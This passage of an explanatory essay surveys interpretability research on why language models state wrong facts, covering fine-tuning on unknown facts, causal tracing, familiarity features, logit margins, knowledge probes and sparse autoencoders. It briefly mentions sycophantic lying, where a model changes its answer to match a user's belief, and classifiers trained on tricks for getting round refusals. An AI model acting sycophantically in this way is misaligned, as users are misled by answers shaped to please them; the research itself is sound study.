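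A more informative experiment would target particular facts. A developer could choose 200 power stations whose capacity the model gets wrong, add several documents about a random 100 of them to the training data, and train the model again. The developer would also train a second copy with the same amount of unrelated text added instead. If only the first copy improved, and only on the 100 stations with added documents, this would be strong evidence that missing text had caused those errors.

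### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning on short questions and answers would add the same capacities with fewer resources, but it can do harm. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, an old Google model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of example answers, and for each set they collected the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

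The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and these had done almost no harm. With longer training it learned them all, but its accuracy on other questions fell. The following equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

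Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned to answer, each as a share of all training examples, and accuracy is in percent. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half gets 40.6% of the test questions right. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its accuracy falls to 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on the facts it had originally known best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. The training and test questions had the same format, so formatting errors probably don't explain the drop. Removing the unknown facts from the training examples prevented most of the decline.

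The best training examples were facts the model already got right some of the time. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. *Gradual Learning* (2024) likewise reports that fine-tuning works better for drawing out existing knowledge than for adding new facts. This may be why EnergyGPT gave better answers without clear signs that it had learned many facts. Its developers stopped training early and used long passages instead of short answers, so Gekhman and colleagues' results may not apply directly to it.

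Later research suggests how the harm arises. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that had newly learned the capacities of 100 power stations might start giving those figures for other stations.

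## Following a factual error through the model's layers

Gaps in the training text can explain why a model never learned a fact, but they cannot explain a recall failure, in which the model has stored the fact and still answers wrongly. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for where recall fails by recording the activations at each layer, changing some of them and checking whether the answer changes.

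### The usual account of recall

Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has two modules. The attention module moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers for the token:

h<sub>l</sub> = h<sub>l−1</sub> + a<sub>l</sub> + m<sub>l</sub>

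Here h<sub>l</sub> is the list after layer l, a<sub>l</sub> is what attention adds and m<sub>l</sub> is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the list for the prompt's last token determines the next token.

Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Researchers usually describe recall in three steps:

1. In early and middle layers, attention gathers the name at its last token, "Tower", and the MLPs add attributes of the tower there, such as its city, its architect and the metal it consists of.
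2. Information about the relation, "is in the city of", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads (the units that make up an attention module) copy the matching attribute to the last token, and the model writes "Paris".

This account comes mainly from work on GPT-style models by Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023). In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a similar pathway in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

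Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues that describes two points on this pathway where an error can begin. The early MLPs may add too little information to the name, so the tower's city is never available to copy, which resembles an encoding failure. Alternatively, the later layers may fail to extract the right attribute, which resembles a recall failure.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find out which activations matter for recalling a fact. The method compares three runs of the same prompt:

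1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which makes the right answer much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one activation to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that activation is

IE = P<sub>restored</sub>(right answer) − P<sub>corrupted</sub>(right answer)

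If the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run, and 0.35 after researchers restore the output of one early MLP at "Tower", then the indirect effect of that activation is 0.30, or 40% of the lost probability. Averaging this effect over many prompts shows which layers and modules usually matter.

In GPT-style models, restoring early MLPs at the last token of the name had large effects, and researchers took these MLPs to be the main place where the models store facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the test on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Restoring early MLPs had large effects in most GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention modules also had large effects.

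A second test gave a different result. The researchers started from a restored run and "severed" one module by setting its output back to the corrupted value. If the indirect effect then falls, the restored information was passing through that module. They applied this to the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated:

| Model | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing MLP |
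|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the MLPs matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that severing understates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They therefore ran a third test, setting a module's output at the last token of the name to zero for five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 most probable tokens were related to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, zeroing early attention reduced this number substantially.

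The third test shows that early attention is needed, but not that it stores the facts. Attention also combines the parts of a name. If it doesn't carry information from "Eiffel" to "Tower", the MLPs have only an unspecified tower to process, and fewer words about the Eiffel Tower will follow. This would also explain why restoring attention helps, since it brings back a clean version of the earlier part of the name. Choe and colleagues do not settle the cause, but one of their two hypotheses concerns how models split names into tokens.

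The model family is also an unreliable guide. Early attention also had a large effect in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it in Llama 3.2 3B caused a clear drop in the third test. Evaluators should therefore trace the model they are investigating rather than assume it works like GPT-2.

Causal tracing also requires the clean run to give the right answer, and this limitation matters more for studying errors. Choe and colleagues used 100 sentences that the model had completed correctly. To trace an error this way, researchers need another prompt for which the model gets the same fact right.

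### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Before a model retrieves anything about a subject, it may register whether the name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of this in Gemma 2 models, which they asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they excluded the rest.

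They then examined the features active at the last token of each name and gave each feature a score:

score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature for which this was highest. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the sign of the score and did the same. The best features were in the middle layers.

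In Gemma 2 2B, the feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, while the feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. As expected, the features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names were active less often.

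Competency Gaps, the method for finding weak topics, only measures which features are active when a model fails. Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features and watched what happened. They did this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations x:

x<sub>new</sub> = x + α × d

Strengthening the feature for unknown names made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the feature for known names was strengthened. Across all the questions, however, strengthening that feature reduced refusals only slightly.

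The added signal was about twice as large as all the activations at that point combined, so these results show the effect of a very strong intervention. Removing the feature is a better test of its normal role. When the researchers altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write in the direction for unknown names, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

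Strengthening the feature for unknown names also affected the recall pathway. The later attention heads that normally copy attributes to the last token attended less to the name, even when it was well known. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has stored.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that the model declines to answer unfamiliar questions by default, but that circuits for known names can override this, sometimes wrongly. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but made something up after the researchers added signals of familiarity to its activations.

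### How a familiar name can lead to an invented figure

A model can recognise a name without having stored the fact needed to answer the question. "South Sudan" appears in many texts, but the country's 2016 rate of access to electricity appears in very few. If the familiar name is enough to suppress "I don't know", the model will give a percentage whether or not it has learned the right one.

This could help explain why models almost never declined to answer in Hung's June audit, where every question named a country. But developers also differ in how strongly they train models to admit ignorance, and Ferrando and colleagues did not test country statistics. They also excluded names for which the model got only one attribute right. This left out some relevant cases, because a model typically recognizes a country's name but is unfamiliar with many of its statistics.

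A signal about the whole question would be more useful than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for one, using activations from just before the reply and only questions the model had tried to answer. They found a feature in Gemma 2B that tended to be more active before wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more active for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. A signal this weak could flag answers for checking, but it would miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

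### Answers that are readable but not chosen

Even after a model has retrieved the right answer, another answer can outrank it in the last layer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) investigated this possibility in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*. This is a different paper from the one by Sok and colleagues on first-token cues, whose title begins similarly.

Eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were tested on 500 questions from the benchmark introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. A question counted as a failure if the first token of the right answer did not get the highest last-layer score among tokens containing letters or digits.

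The right answer is "readable" if researchers can pick out its first token from the model's middle layers. The token has to score higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about someone's birthplace, the competitors are other people's birthplaces. Ruscio and Thompson used three methods, which they call readers:

- The logit lens applies the model's own final step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
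- The tuned reader first translates the earlier activations into the form the last layer uses.
- The probe learns from other questions to tell right answers from competitors.

The right answer was readable in 23–42% of failures with the logit lens, 33–43% with the tuned reader and 27–31% with the probe. Some of these successes are luck, since a random choice among nine tokens is right 11% of the time. As a control, the researchers trained a second probe on randomly chosen "right" answers, and its success rate on the failures was 10–15%.

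The control allows a rough correction for luck. On average, the trained probe succeeded in 29% of failures and the control in 12%. If the trained probe always finds an answer that is really there and otherwise does as well as the control, the share of answers that are really there, s, satisfies

s + (1 − s) × 12% = 29%

so s is about 19%. The readers also disagreed about which answers were readable. All three found the right answer in only 10–16% of failures.

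Even when an answer can be read from a model's layers, the model may not have stored it, since it can guess a birthplace from a person's name. The researchers used competing answers to the same kind of question, but did not match them to the person's likely nationality.

### The margin between right and wrong

In the last layer, each token gets a score called a logit, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. Ruscio and Thompson define the margin as

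M = z<sub>right</sub> − z<sub>wrong</sub>

where z<sub>right</sub> is the logit of the right answer's first token and z<sub>wrong</sub> that of its strongest competitor. If these are 15.2 and 16.0, the margin is −0.8 and the model writes the wrong token.

The researchers then changed the final activations in several ways:

- They raised the support for the right token to the median level among questions the model had answered correctly. This made the right token win in 83–92% of failures.
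- They set the support for the wrong token to the typical level for competitors in correct answers. This worked in only 3–8% of failures.
- They made a change of the same size as the first one in a random direction, which worked in less than 1%.

In most of the remaining failures, the right token gained support but still ranked below the original wrong one. The directions for two tokens can overlap, so strengthening one may also strengthen the other. This happened more often in the small Qwen3 models that the researchers tested separately. Raising the right token's support worked in 47% of failures for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

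The 83–92% doesn't show how often the model had almost found the answer, because the researchers had to supply the right token. The same change might work for a fact the model had never learned, since it raises the token's support to a level that is usually enough for the model to output it. Ruscio and Thompson's results support this interpretation. When they paired readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar margins, the change worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often for the readable ones.

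They also tested whether the model chooses wrong words because they are common. The average final activations favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67–82% of failures, and this preference was related to how often tokens appear in ordinary text. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2–5% of failures, compared with 0.5–2% for a random change, so frequency seems to account for few of these errors.

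### Copying activations from a successful prompt

A better test of recall avoids supplying the answer from outside. Ruscio and Thompson asked the same questions in four formats and found between 18 and 45 pairs per model in which the model answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. For these facts, the model's own successful run can serve as the clean run.

Copying the successful run's activations at the last token of the prompt into the failing run, about three quarters of the way through the layers, made the right first token win in 56–89% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question worked in only 0–12%, so the useful part of the activations was specific to the fact.

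Copying only the late MLPs' outputs from the same question worked in 50–90% of cases, compared with 0–10% for outputs from a different question. Results for the late attention modules were less consistent and differed by model family. In the three Qwen2.5 models, copying attention outputs from the same question worked 44 to 64 percentage points more often than copying from a different question. In the Llama and Mistral models, the difference was 0 to 15 points. This fits Choe and colleagues' finding that attention plays a larger part in Qwen, although they found it in early layers and the samples here are small.

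An evaluator could use the same method on the invented Varn power station, for which the model writes 620 MW when completing an article but 480 MW when answering a direct question. Copying activations from the article run into the question run at a late layer would show little, because the model may already have determined the number by then. The evaluator would learn more by copying one layer at a time, starting from the last. The earliest layer at which the copy changes the answer to 620 indicates when the new figure is available in the article run. As a control, the same copy from an article about another station should not produce 620.

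Ruscio and Thompson's results come from a revised version of their paper. In the first version, a processing error distorted every measurement in the last layer, and they concluded that raising the right token's support almost never helped Qwen2.5-3B. In the revision, it works in 91% of failures. The revision also changed the prompts and the selection of failures, so the error may not account for the whole difference. Some comparisons of smaller groups, including readable versus unreadable failures, remain provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up records. The separate Qwen3 tests avoided this problem and showed a similar pattern.

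### From the first token to the full answer

The margin concerns only the first token, and a model that gets that token right often still gets the full answer wrong. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support and let the models continue, the right first token appeared in 83–93% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31–38%. If the right answer is San Diego, a model that starts with "San" may still write San Francisco.

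The first-token cues that Sok and colleagues tested also left at least half of the errors uncorrected. Here too, some of the corrected answers may be guesses that the first token made easier.

A model that begins 2,200 MW with "2" can still write the wrong number of digits, so an evaluator would have to check the margin at each token of the number to find where the answer goes wrong.

### Facts a model recognises but does not state

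Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare what a model's activations reveal about complete answers with what its output reveals. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect candidate answers and give every candidate a score. They measure knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

For a question about who makes the Volvo B58 bus, the candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Ranking the candidates by the model's probability of writing them put three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K was 0.375. A probe that read the model's activations ordered all eight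 pairs correctly.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one by hand if it was missing. The probe had learned from other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They compared it with three scores based on the model's output:

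- the probability of the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct

The probe gave a higher K than any of the three output scores for every model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge.

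For 56% of questions, none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct. In about one in six of these (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. Luck is unlikely to explain so many cases if there are many candidates. With 50 different wrong answers, for example, a random ranking would put the correct one first only 2% of the time.

These results are good evidence that models can recognise some facts they almost never state. However, researchers give the probe the correct answer to score, much as a multiple-choice test includes the correct answer among its options. Asking the model whether an answer was true worked better than the two measures based on the answer's probability. This suggests that part of the difference comes from how researchers ask, and that a better question might reduce hidden knowledge further.

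Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. When the researchers let the probe choose among the model's own 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. For most questions, an evaluator would already have to know the correct answer to add it to the list. Questions about percentages are an exception, because an evaluator can list every whole number from 0 to 100 and let a probe rank them. If the probe scored 9% highest for South Sudan's access to electricity, this would be evidence of stored knowledge only if the probe also found the correct values for many other countries and years.

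### Reading economic statistics from activations

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, used a probe that estimates numbers without a list of candidates. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded its activations at the last token. A linear regression then learned to estimate the statistic from the 4,096 numbers in layer 25. They tested it on regions outside the states or countries it had learned from. The table shows some of the rank correlations with official figures:

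| Statistic | Model's written answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Personal income per head, US counties | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | −0.43 | 0.62 |

The probe did much better on less common statistics but slightly worse on population and unemployment in US counties. Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". This is true in the sense that the activations contain useful information about each county, but they may not contain its mortgage figures.

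A probe could estimate unemployment from other traits instead. Suppose the activations for a county indicate that it is rural, poor and dependent on coal. If similar counties in the probe's training data had an average unemployment rate of 6.8%, the probe will estimate about 6.8% for this county. If the true rate is 7.1%, the estimate is close, even though the model never learned the rate. Traits that account for about 40% of the variation in unemployment would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.63 without stored values, because 0.63² ≈ 0.40.

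Several of the results point towards this explanation:

- The model's written answers gave the exact population for many counties, while the probe did not reproduce exact values for any of the statistics the researchers plotted.
- For American companies, a prompt with only the company's name worked as well for most statistics as one that also named the statistic. The probe was probably relying on a general description of the company.
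- A probe trained on other statistics usually did worse than the written answers on a new one, so the activations do not seem to hold all numbers in one common form.
- A few dozen official figures were often enough to train the probe, which is what one would expect if it mainly combines a few broad traits.

The burglary result shows how much the official figures can contribute. The model's written answers ranked European regions in roughly the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.43. Reversing that order would give a correlation of 0.43 without using the activations. A probe learns from its training data whether burglary is more common in rich or poor regions, so it can correct the model's mistaken belief about this.

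The probe may also do better partly because it gives each county its own estimate, while the model's written answers, except those for population, clustered on a few values. A model that gives the same figure for hundreds of counties cannot rank them.

Some evidence goes against a purely geographical explanation. Within most states that have at least 50 counties, the probe still did better than the written answers on every statistic compared except population. The activations must therefore distinguish between counties in the same state. But traits such as income and population density also vary within states.

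Buckmann and colleagues also tested whether reasoning would help by comparing Qwen QwQ-32B, which reasons before answering, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from. Reasoning brought no consistent improvement, although the median reply grew from 8 tokens to 1,767. When QwQ estimated overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it visibly worked from general traits, starting with a rough national average and raising it because of the county's economic difficulties. In WikiProfile, by contrast, reasoning recovered many facts that models had encoded, so the lack of a consistent gain here is a further sign that many of these statistics were never stored.

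### Testing for a stored value

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by looking at places whose figures are unusual. The first step is to predict unemployment from ordinary traits, such as income, industry, population density and state, and calculate what is left over:

residual = actual rate − rate predicted from traits

The second step is to do the same for the probe's estimates. Their residuals should correlate positively with the actual ones if the model has stored the rates, but should be unrelated to them if the probe only infers unemployment from these traits.

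Two counties might have similar traits and a predicted unemployment rate of 5%, but a factory closure raised the actual rate in one of them to 9%. If the estimate is 5% for both, that suggests it was inferred from their traits. An estimate of 8.5% for the county with the closure and 5% for the other suggests that the activations contain something about unemployment in the county with the closure. One county is weak evidence, because the model may have read about the closure without ever seeing the rate, so the evaluator needs many counties whose rates are unusual for different reasons.

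Changing the year provides another check. A county's general traits change slowly, but its unemployment rate can double in a recession and fall again. If the probe's estimates follow each county's own rise and fall, and not just the national trend, it is more likely that the model has stored the values.

The same tests would work for energy. If a probe trained on other countries estimated South Sudan's access to electricity at 12%, that would be much closer to the reference figure of 9% than Qwen3-4B's answer of 49%. It would still be weak evidence of a recall failure, because an estimate based on poverty and a long civil war could be just as low. To provide stronger evidence, the probe would have to estimate access accurately for countries where it is much higher or lower than their income suggests.

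## What interpretability cannot establish about factual errors

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an evaluator trains a probe to read countries' rates of access to electricity from a model's activations, and the probe's estimates are no better than guesses based on national income. The model may not have stored the rates, or the evaluator may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or trained the probe on too few countries. A linear probe would also miss rates that the model stores nonlinearly.

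*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On another benchmark, HaluEval, these probes had AUCs of only 0.18 to 0.47. The AUC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, using an almost perpendicular direction in the activations. Some of the 0.99 may come from differences in wording between the correct and incorrect answers, but someone who had tried only the first probes would have wrongly concluded that the activations did not separate correct from incorrect answers on HaluEval.

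How much a failed search should count depends on how often the method finds facts that are there. If p is the probability beforehand that the model has stored the fact, d the method's detection rate and f its rate of false alarms, then

P(stored | not found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With p at 50% and f at 5%, if a method that detects 60% of stored facts finds nothing, there is still a 30% chance that the model has stored the fact. With a detection rate of 95%, the chance falls to 5%. A failed search can therefore be good evidence that the model lacks the fact, provided the evaluator has measured the detection rate. Measuring it on facts that the model states correctly would overstate it, because those are probably the easiest to find. A fairer test would use facts that the model can supply when completing an article but not when asked directly.

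Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found features for the rhyming word before the model started the line. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model did not plan its rhyme or their tool had no feature for the planned word.

### Information the model does not use

A successful probe does not explain an answer either, because the model may not use the information that the probe detects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Some directions in the activations worked for all five kinds. Strengthening such a general direction should have favoured correct answers if the model relied on it, but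 it made performance slightly worse. Strengthening directions specific to one kind of statement did raise the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general directions can therefore help researchers classify statements, even though the model may not use them when it answers.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoder features can work well in a classifier without revealing what the original model computed.

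Researchers can respond by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes, as in activation patching. This gives much stronger evidence than a probe alone, but a negative result is again hard to interpret because a model can reach the same answer by several routes. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport and found one pathway that started from features for Jordan and another that started from the word "sport" and made sports in general more likely answers. Blocking one pathway may leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses that pathway.

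### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Causal tracing shows which layers carry a fact while the model answers. It seems natural to conclude that a developer who wants to correct the fact should edit those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact and then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the parameters of a single MLP, to make the model give a particular false answer. They measured success by

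rewrite score = (P<sub>after</sub> − P<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>before</sub>)

where P is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.98, the score is 0.98.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

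These figures overstate the case against tracing. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, tracing has little variation to predict, and the choice of layer may matter mainly because edits to the last layer work badly.

However, Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and three other editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in editing success. That left much for the tracing results to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results and editing success were most closely related when the researchers edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the same setup as causal tracing. Even then, always editing an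 early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing is a way to answer a different question, namely where information travels while the model processes a prompt, and they do not conclude that it is wrong. They suggest that an edit to one layer may override information that other layers add, in which case many layers could be made to hold a fact even though only some do. They do not test this explanation, and their results come from two old models and short English sentences.

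*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) describes a later editing method that locates parameters before changing them. Editing worked better when the method located parameters for only 200 facts, about a quarter of the dataset, than when it did so for every fact. The paper presents this as evidence that models store similar facts in similar places. Alternatively, a good edit may not require knowing the exact location of each fact, which would fit Hase and colleagues' results.

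Suppose a model gives the capacity of Varn, an invented power station, as 480 MW, which is the old figure, instead of the current 620 MW. A developer might correct the answer by editing layer 6, but this would not show that layer 6 had stored the old figure or that anything had gone wrong there. Even knowing where the old figure was stored would not explain the error. The model might answer 480 MW because most of the training text gave the old capacity, or because later fine-tuning made the new one harder to retrieve.

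### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

An evaluator could use well-known facts to train a probe to tell true statements from false ones, then use it to check a model's claims about power stations. This works only if the probe transfers from one kind of statement to the other and the model represents truth reliably in both.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the second condition on ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took statements from four benchmarks and added typos or stray punctuation, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

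perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers trained new probes on each altered dataset, so the results concern the model's activations and not just how well an old probe transfers.

On simple true-or-false statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. Both the probes and a method that asked the model whether the statement was true did worse as the text became less familiar. The decline was just as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly, so a right answer does not guarantee a robust representation. Negation made no difference to one type of probe, but translation reduced performance more than would be expected from the small change in perplexity.

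The size of the decline is uncertain. Haller and colleagues report its slope as −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another, apparently for the same model, probe and benchmark. They call the slopes standardised, but a slope standardised in the usual way cannot be below −1 in a regression with one predictor.

Some of the changes also make the statements harder to understand. A typo in a power station's name can remove the only clue to which station is meant, so a weaker signal does not necessarily mean that the model stored the fact badly. In WikiProfile, natural rewordings made no significant difference to models' answers.

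Electrical engineering questions were less familiar to the model than American history questions, judging by their higher initial perplexity, but they tended to be more robust when the researchers altered them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a truth probe will be least reliable in the domains that appear least often in the training text.

In newer models, when a probe transfers poorly, the problem is often its training data. Ying and colleagues' probes for any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. They failed (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including this one. Joint training also helped in *The Confidence Manifold*, where it raised the AUC on two other benchmarks by 23 to 42 percentage points for Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B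 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The much older GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points.

A probe can also appear to transfer because the training and test statements contain similar words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training a classifier on the wording alone and comparing it with published probes for Llama 2. When trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier was right 49% of the time and the probes 97%, so wording cannot explain the probes' accuracy there.

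Other transfers failed. After training only on statements that one number is larger than another, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right on 7% of statements that one number is smaller. It had probably learned the order of the numbers instead of whether the statement was true. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right, barely better than chance.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that a probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes classified these statements almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. In the middle layers, they handled both. Probes worked less well when checking a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic. A probe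 trained on stored turbine capacities should therefore not be used to check whether a model has added up five of them correctly.

### What sparse autoencoders miss

Sparse autoencoders promise a list of the concepts a model uses, without an evaluator having to specify them in advance. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some of the tricks that users employ to get around a model's refusals and tested them on others:

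- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks.
- A single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples.
- About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse than the linear probes on new ones.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered for the task. Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had also found them disappointing.

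Detecting harmful requests differs from finding a stored statistic, and the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple alternatives matched autoencoders on several tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied features that indicate whether a question can be answered, which could help explain why models rarely decline to answer. These features transferred inconsistently between datasets. Ordinary probes performed better within a dataset, but their results on other datasets also varied widely.

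An autoencoder can reproduce most of a model's activations and still miss most of the model's concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to analyse, but a feature for one country's power capacity would be active in so little text that losing it would hardly affect the overall fit.

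Autoencoders can also split one concept among several features. The concept of power stations, for example, might be split into separate features for dams, coal plants and news reports about outages. If an evaluator checks only the dam feature, the concept will seem to be missing whenever the model processes a question about coal.

A feature's label does not prove what the feature represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few words associated with supposed reasoning features into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A feature labelled "access to electricity" might likewise respond to the word "electricity" in any context.

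The most convincing defence of sparse autoencoders is that most of these tests measure how well they find concepts researchers already have in mind. *Position* (2025) argues that their strength is discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues partly support this, since autoencoder features helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently. But they believe they could have found this in other ways, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods.

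### From one traced answer to a domain

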